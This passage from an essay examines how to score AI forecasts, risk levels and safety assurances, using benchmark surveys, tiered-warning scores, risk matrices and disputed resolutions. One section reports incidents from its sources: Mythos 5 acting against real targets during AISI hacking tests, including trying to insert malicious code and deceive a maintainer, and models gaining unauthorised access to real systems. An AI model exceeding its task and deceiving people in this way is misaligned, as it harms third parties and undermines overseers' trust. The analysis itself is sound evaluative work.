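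They also published a cautious trend for the other two benchmarks, based on models with simple tools and instructions. It predicted 54% for SWE-bench and 55% for Cybench. Against this trend, the survey's skill would be 0.74 and 0.26, instead of the −0.16 and −0.25 it gets against the higher trend. The higher trend is the right comparison because respondents were forecasting the best score anyone would achieve, but a careless or partisan grader could easily use the lower one.

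Pimpale and colleagues didn't cover OSWorld, and a home-made trend shows how much depends on its shape. The best score was 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of the year. Here are three ways to extend those two points by another 12 months:

| Shape of the trend | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Error | Survey's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 43% | 30 points | 0.58 |
| S-shaped curve | 54% | 19 points | 0.34 |
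| Doubling every eight months | 69% | 3 points | −2.9 |

The doubling trend came closest, but it would have been a strange choice in advance because it passes 100% a few months later. "Trend continuation" doesn't specify a baseline unless the grader also names the data, the curve and the date the data end.

Extrapolating a trend can also underestimate progress when progress speeds up. The predictions for the end of 2026 that Todd found too slow were his estimates of what a "continuation of trend" would imply. In such a period, forecasters could beat the trend just by being optimistic, so doing well for one or two years may not show that they understand much.

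Respondents' reasons help explain the Cybench miss. According to Epoch AI, some stressed how hard the benchmark was without extrapolating from earlier scores, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. As with the Millennium Prize question, a low forecast may therefore have reflected doubt that a result would become official rather than doubt about AI capability.

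### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A Forecasting Research Institute tournament tested forecasters against simple rules on a wider range of subjects. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

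Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

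If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models drove all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker. The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

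Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". This is not unusual. The journal Foresight reported that surprisingly few entrants in a 2024 business forecasting competition beat the no-change model.

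The median of the participants' forecasts beat a typical participant's forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but not that it beat a forecast based on the trend. Medians tend to do well because individual errors in opposite directions partly cancel, as they did for FrontierMath. The skill figures for the AI Digest survey are also for medians, and a typical respondent would have done worse.

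The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. So the result doesn't mean that "no change" is a good way to predict AI. That rule would have missed AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. A company deciding whose AI forecasts to trust should look at the AI questions separately, though there were too few to rank individuals with much confidence.

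The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved the most trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasters' short-run record therefore doesn't support either high or low estimates of AI risk, but this doesn't show that the estimates are equally good. The next large group of questions settles in 2030.

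An AI system's forecast could provide a stricter baseline than any of these simple rules. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, but by a margin so small that it could easily be due to chance. A grader could ask such a program every question on the day the human forecasters answer and store its replies. Asking later would be unfair because a newer model might already know the outcomes.

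### Questions with different base rates

Combining questions can make forecasts look skillful when they aren't. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where the weather is completely unpredictable. Forecasters know only each island's usual range of temperatures, so they should have no skill.

Suppose the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on one of two islands and on 10% of days on the other, and forecasters always give the correct percentage for each. Their average Brier score is 0.09. A grader who pools the islands finds that the temperature was above zero half the time, so the grader uses a baseline of 50%, which scores 0.25. The forecasters' skill then appears to be 0.64, although they only know which island is warmer. Their skill is zero if the baseline is 90% for the warmer island and 10% for the colder one.

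This false skill also makes good forecasters harder to recognise. A forecaster who could predict the weather and cut the average Brier score to 0.06 would have a skill of 0.76 against the pooled baseline, which doesn't look much better than the 0.64 of a forecaster who couldn't. Against the separate baselines, the first forecaster's skill would be 0.33 and the second's would be zero.

AI question sets often mix events that are nearly certain, such as a new record on a popular benchmark, with events that are very unlikely, such as a mass-casualty attack. Anyone who can tell these two kinds apart will seem skilful compared with a baseline that gives every question the same probability, the average frequency across the set.

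Pooling also gives rare events very little weight. Imagine 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 1% of the time:

| | Common events | Rare events | All questions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average Brier score | 0.250 | 0.0099 | 0.130 |
| Forecaster's average Brier score | 0.150 | 0.0199 | 0.085 |
| Skill | 0.40 | −1.0 | 0.35 |

This forecaster does twice as badly as the baseline on rare events, which is the expected result of always giving them 11% instead of 1%. This is almost invisible in the pooled skill of 0.35, even though the baseline uses the right frequency for each type of question. The simple average of the two separate skills is −0.30.

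Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts of winter rain in the United States. They used a score for yes-or-no forecasts that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they grouped places by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores. Wetter places had better forecasts and more influence on the pooled score.

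They recommend calculating skill separately for groups of cases with similar base rates. Another remedy is to redefine the events so that they all have the same base rate. An AI survey could set the threshold for each test at the score that a published trend gives a 50% chance of exceeding, instead of using 80% for every test. They also suggest checking that the baseline gets a skill of zero, which would have exposed the mistake with the islands.

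Scoring forecasts in separate groups gives erratic results when the groups are small. For example, if 50 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 61% chance that none happens.

### Why is "nothing happens" so hard to beat?

Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* points out that if it rains on one summer day in 100, a forecaster who always says "no rain" will be right about 99% of the time. Similarly, when an AI harm such as a serious cyberattack is rare, a forecaster who predicts every day that it won't happen will almost always be right, but will never warn anyone when it is about to happen.

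A forecaster who gives useful warnings may score much worse than a baseline that always predicts "nothing happens". Suppose there are ten serious attacks in 1,000 days. A forecaster warns on 30 days, catching eight attacks, missing two and raising 22 false alarms. The forecaster is right on 97.6% of days, while the baseline is right on 99%. If every error counts equally, the forecaster's skill score against the baseline is 1 − 24/10 = −1.4.

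A missed attack is usually far more costly than a false alarm. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, show that the best naive forecast depends on the costs of errors as well as on the base rate. In this example, if a false alarm costs 1 unit, the totals are:

| Cost of a missed attack | Forecaster | Never warn | Always warn | Skill against the better naive rule |
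|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 10 | 990 | −1.4 |
| 20 | 62 | 200 | 990 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 422 | 2,000 | 990 | 0.57 |

If an event happens on 1% of days, the best naive rule is to warn every day once a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The forecaster is then useful mainly for identifying the days on which people can relax. For an epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance, the threshold is about 332 times. If precautions are cheap, missing an epidemic could well be that much worse than preparing for one that doesn't come, so "nothing happens" may be the wrong baseline for a health ministry even though it is nearly always true.

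Forecasting with probabilities doesn't solve the problem if graders use the Brier score. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 0.3% chance each year has a long-run skill of only 0.003 against someone who always says 0%. Until the event happens, the 0% forecast has no error, so calculating skill would require dividing by zero. The log score is a better choice here because it gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast if the event happens.

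Even with the log score, graders should compare forecasters by subtracting their scores, not dividing them. Suppose a baseline gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance in a given year and a forecaster gives it 1.5%. If no epidemic occurs, the forecaster's penalty is five times the baseline's, for a skill of −4, but the difference is only 0.012. If one does occur, the forecaster's penalty is 1.61 lower than the baseline's, yet the skill is only 0.28.

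## When is a risk level or a safety assurance wrong?

Many AI assessments contain no probability to score. Their authors assign a level, such as "High", or give an assurance, such as "the risk is very low". To check either, a grader first has to work out what the author has committed to:

| Statement | What it commits the author to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "High capability" | The model can do the tasks that define the level | Fair tests in which it can't |
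| "High risk" | Expected harm is above some limit | Much less harm than the limit implies, over many cases |
| "The risk is very low" | The probability of a stated harm is below some limit | The harm, a near miss or a false premise |
| "Cannot be ruled out" | The available evidence didn't exclude the danger | Evidence available at the time that did exclude it |
| "Our safeguards cover every user" | A fact about the safeguards | A single gap |

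A "High" risk level is ambiguous because developers define their levels differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect from the model. One model could be High for OpenAI and still below Google DeepMind's threshold, and both companies could be right. A year without AI-enabled cyberattacks would be some evidence against a claim about expected harm, but almost none against a claim about capability.

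The statement that a risk "cannot be ruled out" is the hardest to refute, because the author can have been right about the evidence at the time even if later tests show that the model was harmless. The phrase also carries little information if the author uses it for every model. It is much more useful when a developer has promised to add safeguards whenever it applies, because the developer then has a reason not to use it routinely.

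A safety assurance can be wrong even if no disaster follows, because one of its premises can be false. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and downgraded its own verdict from February. A grader who looked only for biological attacks would have missed this error.

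### Scoring a level as a decision

A level is easier to score if it tells someone to act. Suppose that missing a real danger costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. If the danger has probability p, staying silent has an expected cost of 20p and warning has an expected cost of 1 − p. Warning is the better choice when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

which is about 4.8%. Imagine 100 models that each have a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Warning about all of them would produce around 90 false alarms, for a cost of 90. Warning about none would produce around ten misses, for a cost of 200. All 100 warnings are right, even though nine times out of ten no harm follows.

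The share of warnings that come true is a poor measure of their quality, because an assessor could raise it by warning only about near-certain disasters. A high share doesn't prove that the assessor warns too rarely, though, since a very good assessor may be able to separate models with a 90% risk from models with a 1% risk. The most informative cases are those that barely qualified for a warning. If the rule is to warn at a 5% risk, harm should follow in about one in 20 of these cases. An assessor is warning far too late if harm follows in half of them.

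The Brier score adds up avoidable losses over every possible ratio between the loss from a missed danger and the loss from a false alarm. Assigning a risk level commits an author to one ratio, so the score for that level should use only that ratio.

### The fixed-risk score for tiered warnings

Weather services have the same problem with warnings that come in several tiers. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, propose a score that treats each boundary between tiers as a separate yes-or-no warning. The penalty at a boundary is

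w(1 − α) for a false alarm, wα for a miss, and 0 otherwise

where w is the boundary's weight and α, the risk parameter, sets the relative cost of a miss. The forecaster does best by issuing the highest tier whose lower boundary has a probability above 1 − α of being crossed. A ratio of 20 to 1 makes α equal to 20/21, which gives the 4.8% threshold again.

Here is an invented scale for the worst incident that a new AI model causes in its first year. "Low" means less than $1 million in damage, "Moderate" up to $100 million, "High" up to $10 billion, and "Critical" anything more. The three boundaries have weights of 1, 2 and 4. An assessor thinks the four outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 32%, 7% and 1%. To keep the numbers whole, the table multiplies every penalty by 21:

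| Level assigned | If damage is Low | If Moderate | If High | If Critical | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20 | 60 | 140 | 12.0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 40 | 120 | 4.6 |
| High | 3 | 2 | 0 | 80 | 3.2 |
| Critical | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6.4 |

"High" is the right level because the chance of damage above $100 million is 8%, which exceeds the 4.8% threshold, and the chance of damage above $10 billion is only 1%. It is right even though the assessor thinks there is a 92% chance that the damage will fall below that category. If the model causes almost no damage, "High" gets a penalty of 3, while "Low" would have got none. An assessor who always assigned "Low" in such cases would usually look better, but their average penalty would be nearly four times as high.

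The level an assessor should assign depends on α, not on the weights, which affect how two assessors compare. If the cost ratio were 5 to 1, the threshold would be 16.7%, and the same assessor should say "Moderate". Two developers can therefore agree on every probability and still assign different levels, so a developer that publishes levels should also publish its cost ratio.

Taggart and colleagues also offer a version with smaller penalties for near misses. A "High" rating would receive a smaller penalty if the damage came to $95 million than if it came to $1 million. The best level then depends on both the chance that the damage crosses the boundary and how far from the boundary it is likely to be.

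They mainly object that, under many existing measures, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning varies from case to case or depends on how common the event is in the sample. One such measure is the share of events that had a warning minus the share of non-events that had one. A forecaster scores best on it by warning whenever the probability is above the event's long-run frequency. For an epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance, that means warning whenever the forecast probability is above 0.3%, regardless of whether a false alarm leads to a press release or a national lockdown.

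### What is wrong with risk matrices?

Many organisations get their risk levels from a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these tables mathematically and found that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks Cox's example of a military standard that ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

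Cox's most serious finding concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. For these, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a rating is high above 0.5 and low below it. Two low ratings make a hazard "Low", and one high rating makes it "Medium":

| Invented hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Level | Likelihood × severity |
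|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Failure of a payment system | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| AI-enabled epidemic | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The only hazard rated "Low" has four times the expected harm of the other two. AI risks often follow this pattern, since fraud is common but does limited harm, while an epidemic would be rare but do enormous harm.

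A matrix also forces an assessor to choose one severity for a hazard that could turn out mild or terrible. The UK's assessment of emerging diseases had this flaw, because it attached one likelihood to one scenario with 200 deaths. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, avoid it by asking for the probability of reaching each severity. The assessor looks up the level for every severity and issues the highest. Here is a small AI version:

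| | Probability below 1% | 1% to 10% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage above $100 million | Low | Moderate | High |
| Damage above $10 billion | Low | High | Critical |

Suppose an assessor assigns a probability of 8% to damage above $100 million and 2% to damage above $10 billion. The first estimate is "Moderate" under the first row and the second is "High" under the second row, so the assessor issues a risk level of "High".

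A grader scores the assessment by treating each combination of a severity and a probability boundary as a separate decision. At a boundary t, the penalty is 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm. Suppose the damage is $500 million. In the first row, the assessor placed the event below the 10% boundary and it happened, so the penalty is 0.9. In the second row, the assessor placed the event above the 1% boundary and it didn't happen, so the penalty is 0.01. The total is 0.91 if all the decisions have equal weight. An assessor can't improve their expected score by choosing a column other than the one they believe is right.

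This makes a matrix checkable, which most are not. The matrix still loses detail, as Cox complained, because probabilities of 1.1% and 9.9% fall in the same column.

### Deriving AI thresholds from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard for developers, so that outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a threshold. For misuse, they start from

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

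and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, below 1 for access limited to trusted customers, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

For cyberattacks, they put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year under public access. The ends of the range give about $13 billion and $133 billion, so public release exceeds the $1 billion benchmark across the whole range. But the benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, while the estimate is a yearly total over many attacks.

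The proposed threshold is much simpler. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to stop one lucky attempt from triggering their rule. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after any success (about 0.25% for one success in ten), so one lucky attempt still triggers the rule. Ten attempts could also miss a dangerous model, since a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten.

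Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and release factors themselves as illustrative values, and they have no measurements of how much any real system of trusted access reduces exposure. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they drop expected harm and ask whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress. They also say that the cyber threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. That makes the threshold easier to check, but it also means the threshold doesn't really come from expected harm.

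### Was "very low" wrong for Claude Mythos 5?

Anthropic's assessments of Claude Mythos 5 are a good test case because the company stated a risk level before a serious incident and changed it afterwards. The level describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment rather than misuse. The model's system card (Anthropic, 2026) called this risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text, and Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The slip shows that, without numbers, readers have little to distinguish the two terms.

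A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models' hacking abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

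Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the misconduct began ten days after that date.

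The safeguards AISI had switched off were filters that block dangerous cyber activity. Their absence is a strong defence of any claim about how safe the public version of the model is, but a much weaker defence of a claim about misalignment, because the filters limit what a model can do and not what it tries to do. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, and it explained that such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary for models with alignment training.

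Other features of the test do make the incident less damning. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found its justifications for this invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

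The lack of harm is weak evidence about the model because it largely reflects the work of the people who stopped the attack. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If graders ignored every attack that someone happened to stop, they could find an assurance wrong only after an attack succeeded.

Nine runs out of 43 also doesn't establish a 21% rate of misconduct, because the cases were connected. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

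The incident is evidence against "very low" but doesn't refute it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader was 90% confident that the risk was very low. They thought testing had a 10% chance of turning up misconduct this serious if the risk was very low, and a 40% chance if it was higher. After the incident, their confidence should fall to 69%. The effect on "low" should be smaller, because "low" is more compatible with a model that sometimes misbehaves badly. AISI's own assurance failed more clearly. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

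The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the individual claims in Anthropic's report lead to "very low", and that Anthropic then chose "low" because it had become less certain. If the level stood for a probability, it should have included that uncertainty from the start. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is sound and the risk is 0.01%, and a 10% chance that the argument fails and the risk is 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.2%, which is 20 times the figure the argument supports, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

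A different set of incidents counts more directly against the report's premise that Anthropic would probably catch and contain misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. Mowshowitz objects that models had this unintended access 141,006 times and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review. Tests may be monitored differently from Anthropic's own internal work, where monitoring matters most for the report's argument, but these incidents are still a good reason to trust the premise less.

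Outside reviewers have found two other ways for an assurance to fail. The first is that the evidence presented for it can be inadequate, even if the assurance is true. In February 2026, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence Anthropic presented didn't adequately support this.

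An assessment can also be right about the level of risk but wrong about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reworded that threshold since its previous report, so anyone grading the assessment needs to know which version applied. A missed early warning matters even when the risk is low, because the threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare before the risk rises.

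## Who decides what happened?

A grader can score a forecast only against an outcome record, the agreed description of what happened. For a temperature forecast, the record comes from a thermometer. For an AI forecast, it may come from a developer's report on its own model, or from one person's opinion about whether a computer game was good. These records can be wrong, arrive late or change later, and the people who write them sometimes have a stake in the answer. Some outcomes never become clear. For example, the biorisk study asked about human-caused epidemics, and experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

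### OpenAI's risk levels in 2025

Besides its benchmark questions, the AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level of its models in four areas by the end of 2025. OpenAI's levels were Low, Medium, High and Critical. Epoch AI lists the median forecasts and the organisers' settlements, which give these Brier scores:

| Area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Settlement | Brier score |
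|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Model autonomy, such as avoiding shutdown | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | None | None |

The organisers left the persuasion question unresolved because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Forecasts on the other three questions had a mean Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

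The organisers nearly left the CBRN question unsettled too. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't be able to settle it, because OpenAI's new framework tracked only biological and chemical capabilities. The organisers later counted it as a yes. Here is what other decisions would have done to the mean:

| CBRN | Persuasion | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out | 0.258 |
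| Yes | No | 0.233 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.283 |
| Left out | Left out | 0.141 |
| No | No | 0.133 |

A very literal grader might choose the last row. The questions were whether OpenAI would report a High score on CBRN and on persuasion, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI no longer had a category with either name. On that reading the forecasters did well, but mostly because OpenAI had reorganised its framework. Three or four questions can't show much about skill, but the same forecasts can look slightly worse than a coin toss or much better, depending on the grading.

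Metaculus also hesitated to settle some questions. In July 2026, its copy of the CBRN question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, still showed a 10% forecast and no settlement. The persuasion question showed no settlement either, although Metaculus had settled the cybersecurity and autonomy questions as yes.

Even the starting levels are in doubt. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's o1-preview model started at Medium for cybersecurity and Low for CBRN, while Epoch AI lists Low for cybersecurity and Medium for CBRN. Epoch AI is probably right, because there would be little reason to ask whether a model will reach Medium for cybersecurity if one already had. A respondent who believed Binksmith and colleagues' version would have thought CBRN was two steps from High instead of one.

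### A capability or a company's decision?

Epoch AI concludes from the CBRN result that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts in biology. OpenAI's statements support a weaker conclusion. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the model, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

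OpenAI said that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements together could push a model past it. Seven outside experts thought that the model could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also described the safeguards as a step taken without definitive evidence. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5.

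The survey question therefore tested two things at once, what the model could do and what OpenAI would decide:

P(High) = P(capable) × P(High, given capable) + P(not capable) × P(High, given not capable)

Suppose one forecaster gave the capability a 30% chance and expected OpenAI to report High if and only if it arrived. Another gave the capability only a 20% chance, but expected OpenAI to report High as a precaution in a quarter of the remaining cases, which made their forecast 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. Once OpenAI reported High, the second forecaster had the better Brier score, 0.36 compared with 0.49, because they had allowed for precautionary reporting, even though they thought the capability was less likely. Epoch AI suggests that some real respondents made the mistake of expecting OpenAI to play down its risk levels.

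Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for CBRN weapons. Anthropic said it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed these protections and might remove them if it didn't. In a longer report, it wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for them. Its policy requires the protections when a model reaches a threshold or when the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it.

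On the prediction site Manifold, the authors of three questions had to decide what this announcement meant:

| Question | Standard for settling it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Will any model released by the end of 2025 be "dangerously ASL-3"? | The author's best judgement | Yes, on 23 May |
| Will Anthropic announce that one of its systems is ASL-3? | A clear public statement "without hedging" | Planned to say yes, then waited |
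| Which danger will first qualify an Anthropic system as ASL-3? | A clear disclosure that a model qualifies | Not yet |

On Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, a trader objected that the question was about dangerous capabilities, not safety measures. The reply was that a model is ASL-3 because it requires those measures. On *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, the question's creator changed their mind after another user pointed out Anthropic's hedge. The third question's creator called the case "a bit dicey". Each decision is defensible under its question's wording, but someone who collected these questions to measure how well people forecast AI capabilities would have three different records of one event.

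More recently, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Anthropic stated in a November 2026 filing that it had met its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic based this on expected progress, not on what its current models could do. FutureSearch decided that the filing didn't settle its own forecasting question about Anthropic's next safety level, because Anthropic named no model in it.

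The threshold can also change. Zvi Mowshowitz expects developers to reword a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. That may be sensible safety policy, but a forecaster who correctly predicted the model's abilities could then be judged wrong.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Forecasters can avoid depending on companies by asking directly what AI can do, but then someone has to judge the answer. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published ten such forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her grades as of 13 August:

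| Area | 80% task | Grade | 20% task | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
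| Designing games | Make a simple game with two hours of play | Probably met | Make an excellent game with ten hours of play | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

(Cotra calls a forecast "falsified" when AI has done the task, which is confusing for the first five, because success there counts in her favour.)

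The mathematics paper is the hardest case to decide. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, and Cotra had assumed that AI had already done the task she gave a 20% chance. Several people then objected that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she judged the task "beaten in spirit", but allowed that AI might not meet the literal condition by the end of the year. Proofs in the following months removed any doubt about the mathematics, but the writing remained in doubt because the Riemann proof consisted of code with no traditional paper.

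Four of the ten answers were still open in August: the party, the four-minute film, the simple game and the paper. Changing any one of them moves the mean Brier score by 0.06. If the other four harder tasks stay unmet, her final score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.28, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the simple game and the paper count as met, the film arrives by the end of December and the party doesn't, she will have four successes out of five at 80% and one out of five at 20%. Those rates match her predictions exactly, and her score will be 0.16.

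Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but that conclusion depends on the disputed answers. Her probabilities add up to five successes over the year, or roughly three by mid-August if successes come at an even rate. There were four successes by then if the simple game and the paper count, about a third more than expected, and two if they don't, about a third fewer.

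Cotra did much of the grading with two AI models, Fable and Sol, which didn't always agree. Fable thought an AI had probably organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it. Sol thought this probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. Fable also counted the four-minute film as done at first, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for an example is a good rule for any grader, but it works less well for birthday parties, which few people would write about, than for weddings. Cotra was sure she would have heard about the first wedding that an AI planned from start to finish.

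Fable wasn't an impartial grader either, because its own success at Pokémon was part of the evidence. The wording of one forecast also changed between January and August, from "a top player" at Slay the Spire 2 to a top player with 50 hours of practice. The change didn't affect the grade, because the best-documented agents had won six of ten games at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one.

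### What tests can and can't establish

A published test score can understate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or longer attempts could bring out abilities that its testers didn't see. Forecasters who doubt AI are therefore at a disadvantage, since one success can show that a model has an ability but a failure can't fully rule it out. A question about the best reported score has a definite answer, though that score partly reflects how hard people tried.

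Scores can also be too high. A model with web access may find the answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI reported 43% for its o3 model on a test of laboratory protocols, then lowered the figure after removing more of these cases.

Another problem is that a test may not have enough hard tasks. As of January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported was four hours and 49 minutes, at a 50% success rate. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even that. She gave a 20% chance to horizons beyond about 40 hours, which she thought METR couldn't measure accurately. If METR can say only that the horizon is above 40 hours, a grader can still use the log score, as with events that haven't happened yet. The score is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whether the true horizon is 41 hours or 400.

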